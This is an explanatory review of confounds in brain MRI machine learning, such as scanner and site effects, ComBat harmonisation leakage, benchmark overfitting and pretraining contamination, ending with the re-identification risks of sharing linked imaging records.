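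These findings are compatible with a field-strength bias. Everyone in the 2011 study had a 1.5 T scan, and the team trained on equal numbers of patients and healthy people, so the model could learn little about the diagnosis from field strength. In that case, different hardware makes individual results noisier but doesn't give the model a shortcut. ADNI also adjusts its scan settings for each type of scanner to keep the images comparable. Abdulkadir and colleagues warn against assuming the same result in less strictly controlled studies.

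### Thirty depression cohorts, split two ways

Depression research provides a large test of what happens when site and diagnosis are linked. ENIGMA is an international consortium whose members process brain scans with the same software and pool the measurements. *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* (Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2024) used ENIGMA data on 5,365 people, 2,288 of whom had major depression, from 30 cohorts. The models received 152 measurements per person, covering the thickness and area of cortical regions and the volumes of deeper structures.

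The team divided the data into ten parts in two ways, each time training models on nine parts and testing them on the tenth. In the mixed-site version, every part contained people from all cohorts. In the held-out-site version, each cohort stayed whole within one part, so the models were tested only on cohorts they had not been trained on. Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* (2025), with 7,012 people and detailed maps of the cortex instead of regional averages. The table gives balanced accuracies with and without ComBat, a statistical correction for site effects.

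| Data and model | Mixed sites | Mixed sites, ComBat | Held-out sites | Held-out sites, ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional measurements, best mixed-site model | 0.639 | 0.525 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| Regional measurements, random forest | 0.613 | 0.507 | 0.518 | 0.506 |
| Detailed maps, linear model | 0.551 | 0.478 | 0.528 | 0.520 |
| Detailed maps, deep network | 0.578 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.508 |

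Knowing only which cohort each person belongs to is enough to beat the score of 0.639, without any brain measurements. Four of the 30 cohorts contain only patients, while in the largest cohort only 25% are patients. Based on the cohort sizes that Belov and colleagues list, giving everyone in a cohort the diagnosis that is more common there would give a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 77%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.66.

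Belov and colleagues tested this explanation by equalising the numbers of patients and healthy people in every cohort and leaving out the cohorts with no healthy people. With all sites still mixed, accuracy fell from 61% to 53%. They could also use the same measurements to identify a person's site much better than depression, and the type of scanner best of all.

Mixing sites can also make one group of patients look easier to diagnose than another. When Belov and colleagues compared people taking antidepressants with healthy people, balanced accuracy was 0.716 with mixed sites but 0.560 on held-out sites. A reader who saw only the mixed-site result might conclude that depression requiring medication is visible on a scan.

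The signal for bipolar disorder seems to transfer somewhat better between sites. *Using structural MRI to identify bipolar disorders*, an ENIGMA study of 3,020 people at 13 sites, reports an accuracy of 65.2% with the data pooled and 58.7% when it held out each site in turn. Healthy people made up 72% of that sample, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the balanced accuracies for depression.

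### How ComBat works

Harmonisation is any adjustment meant to remove site effects. ComBat, a common method borrowed from genetics, works on one measurement at a time. *Multi-atlas Ensemble Graph Neural Network Model For Major Depressive Disorder Detection* (2024) applies it to functional MRI and defines the terms of its model, which has the form

y_ij = α + X_ijβ + γ_i + δ_iε_ij

Here y_ij is the measurement for person j at site i, such as the volume of the hippocampus. The overall average is α, and X_ijβ is the expected effect of characteristics such as age and sex. Site i adds γ_i to everyone's measurement and multiplies the remaining individual variation, ε_ij, by δ_i. ComBat estimates these values and then removes the two site effects:

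y*_ij = (y_ij − α − X_ijβ − γ_i) / δ_i + α + X_ijβ

For small sites, where estimates are unreliable, ComBat also uses the site's other measurements to keep the correction from being too extreme.

The model assumes that a scanner shifts and stretches a measurement in the same way for everyone. It also assumes that, once X accounts for characteristics such as age and sex, any remaining difference between sites comes from the site, not the people. The second assumption fails when one site has more patients than another.

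Suppose now that hospitals A and B have identical scanners, and that the disease shrinks the hippocampus from 3.5 to 3.0 cm³. Hospital A, with 80% patients, averages 3.1 cm³, and hospital B averages 3.4 cm³. If X doesn't include the diagnosis, ComBat treats the 0.3 cm³ difference as a scanner effect and moves both averages to 3.25 cm³. Across the two hospitals, patients now average 3.09 cm³ and healthy people 3.41 cm³. The difference has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.32 cm³, so ComBat has erased over a third of a real disease effect. If A had only patients and B only healthy people, ComBat would have erased the whole effect.

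### How ComBat can leak the answer

An obvious solution is to include the diagnosis in X, so that ComBat preserves the disease effect. This is reasonable when researchers want to estimate the average difference between patients and healthy people. In a test of a diagnostic model, it leaks the label. Rearranging the correction shows how:

y*_ij = (y_ij − γ_i) / δ_i + (1 − 1/δ_i)(α + X_ijβ)

Unless δ_i is exactly 1, each person's corrected measurement depends partly on X_ij, which now contains their diagnosis. Suppose ComBat estimates that the disease shrinks the hippocampus by 0.5 cm³, and that δ_i is 2 at one site. Two people of the same age and sex at that site have identical raw measurements, but only one is a patient. After correction, the patient's hippocampal volume is 0.25 cm³ smaller than the other person's. A model could use that difference to recover the diagnosis. A hospital also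 couldn't calculate the corrected value without already knowing the diagnosis.

Fitting ComBat to the whole dataset before splitting it leaks information, even if the covariates leave out the diagnosis, because the test scans affect the correction applied to the training scans. Rosenblatt and colleagues expect this leak to matter when patients and healthy people come from different sites.

Belov and colleagues avoided both leaks. They estimated the correction from the training data only, preserving the effects of age, sex and head size but not diagnosis, and then applied it to the test data. A site outside the training data has no γ or δ to apply, so Goya-Maldonado and colleagues harmonised the training sites first and then adjusted the new sites to match them. A hospital could do the same, but it would need a batch of its own scans before it could process the first patient. If its patients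 were sicker than those in the training data, ComBat would again treat some of the disease as a scanner effect.

### Does ComBat do more good than harm?

Belov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ComBat preserved or even strengthened the effects that researchers were looking for. In the depression benchmark, ComBat also worked as designed. After harmonisation, the models could no longer identify the site, and the mixed-site scores fell to about the same level as the held-out-site scores. Researchers who had only the mixed-site data would therefore have got a more realistic estimate of how the models would perform at new sites by using ComBat.

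Belov and colleagues acknowledge that ComBat may also have removed some real signs of depression. However, their models were close to chance on held-out sites even without ComBat, so there was probably little transferable signal to remove. Two other versions of the method, one allowing for curved effects of age and the other for differences in how measurements vary together, didn't improve performance on those sites.

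ComBat doesn't always remove the whole shortcut. In the follow-up study, it lowered the linear model's mixed-site score from 0.551 to 0.478 but the deep network's only from 0.578 to 0.561. The network was still at chance on held-out sites, so it may have been using site differences more complicated than a shift and a stretch. A held-out-site test is therefore better evidence than a harmonised mixed-site test. ComBat can still be worth using if it improves the score on held-out sites, but it didn't in these two studies.

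### The scanner is recognisable before any training

ComBat was designed for measurements such as cortical thickness. A foundation model instead turns each scan into hundreds of numbers, called features, that mean nothing individually. Developers often leave the model frozen, with its weights unchanged, and train only a simple classifier on its features. If that classifier can identify the scanner, the pretraining may not be the cause.

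*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) tested whether a model learns the disease or the scanner using ABIDE, a public collection of scans from autism studies at many centres. The main test used three networks of the same design and scans from 546 people at six sites. One network was pretrained on about 41,000 UK Biobank scans, one was pretrained on CT scans, and one was untrained, with random weights. The score runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect.

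| Input to the classifier | Score for identifying the site |
|---|---|
| Features from the network pretrained on brain MRI | 0.95 |
| Features from the network pretrained on CT | 0.93 |
| Features from the untrained network | 0.96 |
| The scan itself, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels | 0.95 |

The last row comes from a smaller sample and a single split of the data, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. A scan of 1,728 voxels is too coarse to show much anatomy, and the same shrunken images predicted sex with a score of only 0.33. The site information was already in the scans, and the networks preserved it. Rahbar found the same pattern at six other sites in ABIDE's second release, although the scores were somewhat lower.

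The participants' recorded characteristics don't explain the result. After Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and autism diagnosis from the features, the networks kept at least 95% of their site scores. Other differences, such as how much people moved, could still contribute. Rahbar also left the skull in place and didn't align the scans to a template, so head position may have helped to identify the site.

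Pretraining gave no reliable advantage for predicting age, sex or diagnosis either. With a single split of the data, the pretrained networks led the untrained one by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons. When the results were averaged over 50 splits, the pretrained networks led by that much in only one comparison, and the untrained network did so in nine. Rahbar recommends that anyone testing a frozen model this way also report the scores for an untrained copy and for the raw scan. Both tests take little work, and without them a developer could easily credit pretraining with information that was already plain in the image.

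Removing site information from a network's features can harm its performance. Rahbar used scans from two sites to train a decoder, which turns the features into an outline of each brain structure. The decoder reached a Dice score of 0.84 on other sites, so the site differences had done little damage. When Rahbar removed the feature directions that identified the site, at every stage of the network, the overall score fell to 0.18 and the score for the hippocampus fell from 0.83 to almost zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the overall score at 0.83, so the directions that identified the site must also have carried information about anatomy.

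### Why do frozen features fail on new datasets?

A model can contain information about the scanner without relying on it. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, tested whether this information explains why frozen models do badly on new data. They used 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets, covering healthy people and people with tumours, multiple sclerosis, stroke, epilepsy or neurodegenerative disease. They used a classifier to identify each scan as T1, contrast-enhanced T1, T2 or FLAIR.

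Hospitals don't need AI to identify the type of scan, but the task suits this experiment because every dataset has labels for it, whereas the disease labels barely overlap between datasets. The scan type is also clearly visible in the image, so a failure can't be due to missing information.

Luu and Tuchinov compared eight representations (ways of turning a scan into features). They first tested each one within a single dataset, using different patients for training and testing. Then they trained the classifier on 16 datasets and tested it on the one left out. The table gives balanced accuracies, and the last two columns are averages over the ten datasets with more than one type of scan.

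| Representation | Identifying the dataset | Scan type, within a dataset | Scan type, on a new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 simple image statistics | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Untrained network | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| MedicalNet (trained on MRI and CT) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| SwinUNETR (trained on CT) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| BrainIAC (brain foundation model) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| BrainFM (brain foundation model) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
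| 3DINO (trained on many body parts) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SAM-Med3D (trained on many body parts) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Every representation lost a lot of accuracy on new datasets, and even the best would get more than a quarter of the answers wrong. But the loss had little to do with how well the features identified the dataset. 3DINO was the best both at identifying the dataset and at recognising scan types in new data.

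Luu and Tuchinov give a geometric explanation. If each scan had only two features, it would be a point on a map. In one dataset, the T2 scans might lie east of the T1 scans, so a classifier trained on it learns to call a scan T2 if it lies far enough east. In another dataset, the T2 scans might lie north of the T1 scans. The two types are just as easy to separate there, but the classifier fails because both lie equally far east.

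If the scan types differed in the same direction in both datasets' features, and the datasets were only offset from each other, subtracting each dataset's average from its features would solve the problem. Luu and Tuchinov tried this, and it made no significant difference to scan-type recognition for any of the representations. Subtracting the average shifts all the scans in a dataset by the same amount, so it can't change the direction in which the scan types differ.

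They then measured how well the directions agree. For each dataset, they drew an arrow from the dataset's centre to the average position of each scan type. They compared each arrow with the average arrow for the same scan type in the other datasets by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The direction consistency is the average of these cosines.

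Direction consistency was 0.11 to 0.21 for the first four representations in the table, 0.30 for BrainFM, 0.45 for 3DINO and 0.48 for SAM-Med3D. Across all representations and held-out datasets, higher consistency went with better recognition of scan types (a rank correlation of 0.60). Some of that correlation is built in, because calculating consistency requires the held-out dataset's labels. When the team calculated consistency from the training datasets alone, it still ranked the representations fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69.

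A model can have consistent directions and still score poorly on new datasets. BrainIAC had a consistency of 0.46 but scored only 0.50. Its arrows pointed in similar directions, but they were short compared with the spread of the scans around them, so the scan types overlapped.

### Why removing the dataset signal didn't help

Luu and Tuchinov tried four standard methods for removing dataset information from the features. Two delete the directions that identify the dataset, one matches the datasets' averages and spreads, and one trains a small network to make the datasets indistinguishable. None of the 32 combinations of method and representation significantly improved recognition of scan types in new datasets, and seven made it significantly worse.

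The map explains this too. If T2 lies to the east of T1 in one dataset and to the north in another, a scan far to the east probably comes from the first dataset. The east direction therefore carries information about both the dataset and the scan type, and deleting it removes both. One of the deletion methods, LEACE, reduced scan-type recognition within the training data by 0.14 to 0.24 for the seven networks. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.05.

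Rahbar had also found that removing site information gave no significant benefit on held-out sites, and suggested that the features contained too little clinical information for removal to help. Luu and Tuchinov's result weakens that explanation, because removal did not help even with information that the features clearly contained. Their result fits better with Rahbar's segmentation experiment, where site and anatomy shared the same directions.

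Sex, which ten of the datasets recorded, was a partial exception. Classifiers predicting it in a new dataset had balanced accuracies of only 0.51 to 0.69. For the classifier using simple image statistics, subtracting each dataset's average raised balanced accuracy from 0.51 to 0.61, and also matching the spreads raised it to 0.65. Part of its failure therefore came from a shift between datasets that this type of correction can fix. The foundation models gained little or nothing from the corrections.

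The two studies also differ on pretraining. Rahbar's pretrained networks were no better than an untrained one, nor were the two brain-specific models in Luu and Tuchinov's test. But two other models in that test, 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, beat the untrained network on all ten datasets. With random weights, 3DINO's own network scored only 0.50, so its advantage came from training, not its design. Luu and Tuchinov suggest that varied training data teach a model to represent contrast the same way for every scanner. This is still a hypothesis because they tested only two such models, and the advantage almost disappeared when the models predicted sex.

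These results apply to simple classifiers trained on frozen features. A developer who retrains the whole model for a task might get better results on new datasets. Recognising a scan type is also much easier than diagnosing a disease, and neither study tested how well a model that diagnoses dementia or tumours works on new datasets. A classifier for a subtle disease probably would not transfer better than one that tells T1 scans from T2, but the loss in performance could be quite different in size.

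### What has helped so far

Testing on held-out sites is the most reliable way to detect the problem, but doesn't fix it. It also misses any link that all the sites share, such as one between field strength and diagnosis, so testers still need to compare people scanned at the same field strength. They should report each site's results separately, although results from small sites are erratic. In the bipolar study, accuracy at individual sites ranged from 45% to 81%.

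Scanning the same people on several machines separates the effect of the scanner from differences between the people. If a model gives someone a 30% risk of dementia on one scanner and 60% on another a few days later, the disease can't be the reason. Rahbar cites a travelling-subject study by Yamashita and colleagues, in which scanner differences and recruitment differences were each about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study. Luu and Tuchinov cite another study, in which 20 people had scans on eight scanners. Models trained with anatomical labels or ages gave stable features, while models trained without labels, including BrainIAC, did not. Researchers can also use paired scans to correct a model's features, but few public datasets include such scans.

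Varied training data look promising, and not all of them have to come from real scanners. Rahbar points to SynthSeg, a program for outlining brain structures that was trained on images with randomly varied scan settings. Preprocessing also matters. Luu and Tuchinov raised MedicalNet's score on new datasets from 0.44 to 0.60 just by changing how they scaled the brightness of its input, a bigger gain than any of the four removal methods achieved. Switching 3DINO from the scaling used in its pretraining to z-score scaling lowered its score from 0.72 to 0.62.

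Simpler inputs may be less sensitive to the scanner. In Petersen and colleagues' study, a model that used only age, head size and the volumes of two brain regions beat a 3D network that received the whole scan. *Early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* (2022) also used measurements of brain regions and reports that its classifiers generalised well between ADNI and OASIS. But its balanced accuracy of 90.6% for separating Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing comes from training and testing on the two datasets combined, so it doesn't measure performance on a site left out of training.

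If a model still fails at a new hospital, the practical option is to adapt it using labelled scans from that hospital. Luu and Tuchinov recommend this for frozen models, although they didn't test it. The hospital has to choose the scans carefully. If its patients were mostly scanned on the emergency department's scanner and its healthy people on a research scanner, adaptation will teach the model a new shortcut, and testing on more scans from the same two machines won't reveal it.

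## Does a public benchmark stay valid after years of use?

Scores on a public test set can become inflated once enough people have used it, even if it has correct labels, no repeated patients and a good mix of scanners. Developers publish the models that score well and drop the rest, so the best published score partly reflects luck with those particular patients.

Take 20 models that would each classify 80% of new patients correctly, and test them all on the same 200 patients. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of

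√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is 80 + 1.87 × 2.8, or about 85%. The winner is no better than the other 19 models and would probably score about 80% on new patients.

| Models | Patients | Models' errors | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | Independent | 85% |
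| 100 | 200 | Independent | 87% |
| 20 | 2,000 | Independent | 82% |
| 20 | 200 | Correlation of 0.75 | 83% |

The last row is more realistic, because models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same patients.

A single developer can cause the same inflation by trying 20 settings and reporting only the best score. If each score also guides the next change, the model gradually adapts to those 200 patients, which is called adaptive overfitting. Adaptive overfitting can also happen across a field, when researchers build on published designs that did well on the same test.

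*Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson et al., 2020) describes a similar problem for hypothesis tests. If 100 teams each test a different false hypothesis on one open dataset at the usual 5% level, about five will get a significant result. Each team ran only one test, so none sees any need to correct for the others. Repeating the analysis on the same data would reproduce the false positive. One remedy is to make the significance threshold stricter as tests accumulate, but this would make real effects harder for later researchers to detect.

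### Are published improvements larger than chance?

Li and Oluwadare note that Maier-Hein and colleagues found in 2018 that a benchmark's design and choice of test cases can change which imaging method ranks first. According to Vangala and colleagues, Varoquaux and Cheplygina identified small test sets and data leakage in 2022 as the two main causes of over-optimistic results in medical imaging.

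In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat existing ones, but only 13% of classification papers and 10% of segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

| | Classification papers | Segmentation papers |
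|---|---|---|
| Median improvement | 0.01 in accuracy | 0.01 in Dice |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Papers with over 5% risk of a false claim | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with over 30% risk of a false claim | 58% | 25% |

A false claim here means the top method isn't really better than the runner-up. The risk depends on how often two models disagree. Papers rarely report this, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from other datasets. Their conclusions held when they used higher and lower estimates.

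A gain of 0.01 in accuracy can easily arise by chance on a small test set. Suppose a new model gets five more images right than an old one on a test set of 500. They disagree on 45 images, with the new model right on 25 and the old one right on 20. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about 28% of the time. With 4,000 images and the same proportions, it would occur about 2% of the time. Christodoulou and colleagues likewise conclude that confirming a gain of 0.01 in accuracy would take a test set at least eight times the usual size.

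Their estimates account only for chance in the choice of test images. If a team tried several versions of its method on those images and reported only the best result, the risk of a false claim would be higher.

### Has reuse done less harm than feared?

The best evidence that a public benchmark stays valid after years of use comes from ordinary photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for a benchmark that researchers had used heavily for years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the models kept almost the same order, and gains on the old images corresponded to slightly larger gains on the new ones. If reuse had led to higher scores mainly through luck, the newer models would have lost much of their lead. Accuracy probably fell because the new images were harder.

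The ImageNet result suggests that old benchmarks can still separate clearly better models from worse ones, but it doesn't support trusting a one-point lead on a small set of brain scans. The ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so chance differences between models are about 16 times smaller than on a test set of 200 patients.

### When the test scans were in the pretraining data

Developers pretrain foundation models on the same public archives that supply many test sets, so a model may already have been trained on the scans used to test it. FOMO60K, the pretraining set for the FOMO25 challenge, combines 16 public sources, including BraTS, OASIS-1 and OASIS-2. Cerri and colleagues list the sources, but they shuffled the participants to protect their privacy, which makes it harder to check whether a particular person is included.

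In *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 20,000 brain scans from FOMO300K and checked how many of their test scans were also in the pretraining data.

| Test | Test scans also used in pretraining |
|---|---|
| Cognitive impairment, OASIS-1 | 37 of 235 (15.7%) |
| Age, six datasets | 312 of 3,578 (8.7%) |
| A gene mutation in glioma | 0 of 495 |
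| Tumour outlines, BraTS | 0 of 1,350 |

The true overlap is probably larger, because the check matched only identical file paths and would miss a different scan of the same person. FOMO60K includes 1,688 OASIS-1 scans from 416 people, about four each. Pang and colleagues' pretraining sample included 264 OASIS-1 scans. If those were drawn at random from a collection of the same size, about half of the people in the impairment test would have at least one scan in the pretraining sample.

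The zero result for BraTS is also doubtful. The pretraining sample included 1,027 scans from a BraTS collection in FOMO60K. That collection draws partly on the 2021 BraTS release, which also supplied 1,251 of the 1,350 test cases. Path matching would miss any copies that the FOMO team had renamed.

### What can a model gain without the labels?

Pang and colleagues didn't use diagnoses in pretraining, so their models couldn't have memorised them at that stage. But a model might learn to represent the scans used in pretraining more accurately than scans of new people, which would raise its test score.

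*Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) tested this idea with language models. For each of 25 text-classification tasks, Dubey gave a model extra pretraining on either the unlabelled test texts or the same number of other texts from the task. Both versions then learned from the same 50 or 100 labelled examples. Extra pretraining on the other texts raised average accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Average accuracy with the test texts differed from that result by less than half a point, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

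Results from other fields are less reassuring:

- Moscovich (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that steps such as rescaling the whole dataset before splitting it can bias a score substantially in either direction, even without using labels.
- *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that up to 10% of the images in popular vision benchmarks also appear in pretraining data, with a pronounced effect on test results.
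- *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compared models on microscope images from TCGA, a public cancer archive, and from other sources. A measure of robustness was typically 1.36 times as high on TCGA images for models pretrained on TCGA, and 1.26 times as high for the others. For one model pretrained only on TCGA, it was 2.5 times as high.

In the pathology study, even a model trained on ordinary photographs did 1.21 times as well on the TCGA images, which means that much of the increase did not come from overlap. The model with the largest increase still led after the researchers removed the TCGA cases, so overlap seems to have exaggerated its lead but not created it.

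Developers could measure the effect in brain MRI by copying Dubey's design. They would pretrain one model on an archive that includes the test patients, and another on the same archive with those patients replaced by other people from the same sources. If both models then received the same labelled examples and the same test, any consistent difference in score would come from the overlap. Pretraining twice takes a lot of computing, but a smaller version of the model would give a first estimate.

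Overlap between pretraining and test data is more serious if the pretraining data include labels. For each overlap, *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) reports whether the overlapping data had labels and which recordings they covered. It also distinguishes overlap with the test dataset from pretraining on similar data from elsewhere, which is a legitimate advantage. The widely used EEG model LaBraM was pretrained on a dataset that researchers also use for testing, and no version exists without that dataset. *NeurDuo-EEG* keeps LaBraM's result in its comparison but marks the overlap.

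### How can an outsider detect contamination?

If developers publish a full list of their pretraining scans, a tester can check it for benchmark scans by comparing patient identifiers and image hashes. Without a list, the tester has to look for signs of overlap in the model's behaviour, and these signs can be misleading.

Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, tried four detection methods on models that answer questions about medical images. They also ran the text-based methods on BLIP-2, an older general model unlikely to have been trained on the medical benchmarks.

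Two of the methods look for test answers that are unusually easy for a model to predict. Both also flagged BLIP-2, so they did not detect contamination reliably. A third checks whether a benchmark is more predictable to a model in its published order than in shuffled orders, which could happen if the model had learned from the published file. On one benchmark, this method flagged all five of the other models tested but not BLIP-2, which is much better evidence of exposure. The method only works on models that assign probabilities to text, so it can't test a network that only turns brain scans into features.

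The fourth method searches for close matches between test images and a public collection of 1.85 million medical figures. It flagged 19.8% of the images in the SLAKE benchmark with one image-comparison model and 4.2% with a stricter one. The researchers inspected 20 flagged images by eye and found at most one possible duplicate. The rest were similar views of different patients.

*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) suggests another check for pathology models. If a simple classifier can identify the patient or hospital from a model's frozen features, the audit treats this as a sign of contamination. This check would produce false alarms for brain MRI, because even Rahbar's untrained network identified the scanning site almost perfectly. A tester would need to show that a pretrained model identifies test patients better than an untrained copy does.

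### Protecting a test set

Organisers can limit these problems by controlling who gets the scans, who gets the answers and how often anyone receives a score.

| Protection | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public scans, withheld outcomes | Training on the answers | Teams can pretrain on the scans or tune to repeated scores |
| Hidden scans, with teams submitting code | Pretraining on test scans or labelling them by hand | Teams can still tune to repeated scores |
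| Limited attempts | Most tuning to the test set | The best of many teams is still partly lucky |
| New patients each year | Overfitting that builds up over time | Scores from different years may not be comparable |

Limits on attempts matter most when teams submit predictions and receive exact scores. A team could change its prediction for one patient, see whether the accuracy rises or falls, and so learn that patient's diagnosis. With 200 patients and two possible diagnoses, about 200 attempts would reveal every patient's diagnosis. This is much harder when teams submit code instead, because they never have the test scans.

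Brainclinics' *TDBRAIN dataset* contains EEG recordings from psychiatric patients. The curators withhold 30% of the clinical and treatment outcomes and keep a separate validation set for diagnoses. Researchers enter their predictions in a spreadsheet and send them to Brainclinics, which scores them and posts the results online. A journal reviewer who doubts a claim can check the posted result or ask the authors to submit their predictions for scoring.

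Withholding outcomes works particularly well when a benchmark tests predictions of treatment response. An expert could label a tumour by looking at a public scan, but nobody can tell from a recording made before treatment whether the patient later improved. Posting results also makes failures harder to hide. However, the instructions set no limit on attempts, so it would help if teams reported how many they had made with each posted result.

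### FOMO25: a hidden test on hospital scans

The FOMO25 challenge, described in *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026), combined several of these protections. Teams submitted finished models as software containers, and the organisers ran them in a secure computing cluster on private scans from Danish hospitals. One track allowed pretraining only on FOMO60K, and the other allowed any data. Each team had one final attempt per task in each track.

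The models had to detect infarcts in 320 test cases, outline meningiomas in 107 and estimate age in 800. The table shows selected results from the FOMO60K track. The last row shows a conventional model that the organisers trained on the Danish validation cases without any pretraining, so it had the advantage of learning from the same hospitals as the test cases.

| Entry | Place | Infarct AUC | Meningioma Dice | Average age error |
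|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOMO2JOMO | 1 | 0.782 | 0.095 | 11.0 years |
| Dolphins_creators | 2 | 0.684 | 0.261 | 12.7 years |
| MaastrichtU-CDS | 3 | 0.688 | 0.181 | 16.2 years |
| TUKE | 4 | 0.750 | 0.046 | 12.0 years |
| ashash | 9 | 0.789 | 0.003 | 17.6 years |
| Trained on Danish cases | – | 0.68 | 0.24 | 13.1 years |

Across both tracks, 16 of the 19 foundation models ranked above a conventional model trained on the same labelled cases as the entrants. This is good evidence that pretraining helps when labels are scarce. But none of the models is close to clinical use. Even the overall winner produced tumour outlines that barely overlap the experts' outlines. It won because the organisers averaged each team's ranks across the three tasks.

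Munk and colleagues also compare the best entry for each task with the model trained on Danish cases. This comparison favours the entrants, because the best of ten is chosen after the test. With 160 patients in each infarct group, the best of ten equally good models with independent errors would score an AUC about 0.04 above its true value on average. The best infarct entry led by 0.105, so luck probably doesn't explain all of the lead. The lead for meningiomas, less than 0.02 in Dice, is much less convincing.

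The exact ranks mean little, because the AUCs of the top two infarct models differ by 0.007, while the margin of error for each is about 0.05. Munk and colleagues recalculated the ranks 10,000 times on random resamples of the test cases and advise readers to compare groups of similar teams, not individual ranks. These groups also need careful reading, because FOMO2JOMO is alone in the top group even though Dolphins_creators did far better on meningiomas. The rule was meant to count a team as superior only if it did better on every task. The statistical test looked for differences in either direction, which may explain the contradiction.

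The FOMO25 results page also shows how a ranking can change when the scores don't. The page includes a team, FARM, that is missing from the paper's table, and it lists TUKE and MaastrichtU-CDS as tied for third. Without FARM, MaastrichtU-CDS moves up on two tasks and TUKE on only one, so MaastrichtU-CDS takes third alone.

Teams could try their models on the leaderboard's validation cases as often as they liked, and they submitted 322 containers. These cases were separate from the final test but came from the same group of hospitals, so tuning a model to them could raise its test score without making it better at other hospitals.

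The next round, FOMO26, has seven tasks, with results scheduled for October 2026. Two of the new tasks use frozen features, so teams can't fine-tune their models. This addresses a weakness of FOMO25, where a team could do well because of its pretraining or its skill at adapting the model. In *FOMO26*, Cerri, Munk and colleagues explain that the first three tasks continue from 2025 so that researchers can compare results between years. If the test patients are also the same, an improvement could partly reflect another summer of leaderboard feedback. Using new patients would avoid this, and the organisers could still compare the two years by running the containers submitted in 2025 on the new scans.

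## Can linked records be shared without exposing patients?

The datasets that allow the most informative tests are usually the hardest to obtain, because the details testers need can also identify patients. For example, a hospital, scan date, age and sex may together match only one person.

Suppose an archive holds scans of 40,000 patients from eight hospitals of equal size, collected evenly over ten years. One record describes a 71-year-old woman with a rare form of dementia.

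| Column added | Share of patients who match | Patients expected to match |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40,000 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 20,000 |
| Exact age | 1 in 50 | 400 |
| Hospital | 1 in 8 | 50 |
| Year of scan | 1 in 10 | 5 |
| Rare diagnosis | 1 in 100 | 0.05 |

If the columns are unrelated, the chance that another patient in the archive matches her on all five details is about 5%. Giving her age as a ten-year band and leaving out the hospital would raise the expected number of other patients who match her to about four, but testers could then no longer score a model separately for each hospital.

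A neighbour who knows everything about a patient except her diagnosis would find about five matching records. If all five list dementia, the neighbour learns her diagnosis without knowing which record is hers.

A unique record identifies someone only once it is connected to a name, as Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) stress in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*. They cite an analysis of participant tables from brain-imaging datasets, which found that clinical scores were unlikely to identify people but that demographic details were riskier, because many combinations were probably unique. *Pseudonymisation of neuroimages and data protection* reports another study's conclusion that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

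Some protections remove little of the information a tester needs. For example, shifting all of a patient's dates by the same number of days hides when the scan took place but preserves the time from scan to diagnosis.

### Matching scans to photographs

A full-head MRI scan also records the shape of the face. Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, photographed 84 volunteers who had recently had a research scan. They used commercial software to match the photographs to faces reconstructed from the scans. The top match was correct for 70 people (83%), and the correct scan was among the top five matches for 80 (95%).

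Commercial software has since reached a re-identification rate of 98%. After Microsoft restricted access to its face-recognition service, *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants* (Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues, 2025) tested free programs on 182 people. The best rate was 59%, according to Pernet and colleagues.

These experiments were easier than most real searches would be, because every photograph had a matching scan in a small pool. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* notes that finding a known person in a set of scans is easier than identifying an unknown scan that could belong to anyone in the world. For scans with the face removed, Pernet and colleagues cite match rates that fall as the pool grows, from 9.6% with 157 candidates to 0.8% with 6,500 and 0.03% with 865,000.

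However, linked records can shrink the pool again. Someone who uses sex, age and hospital to narrow 40,000 patients to 50 can match faces much more easily than someone who has only the faces. Removing faces from the scans and making the records less precise therefore work best together.

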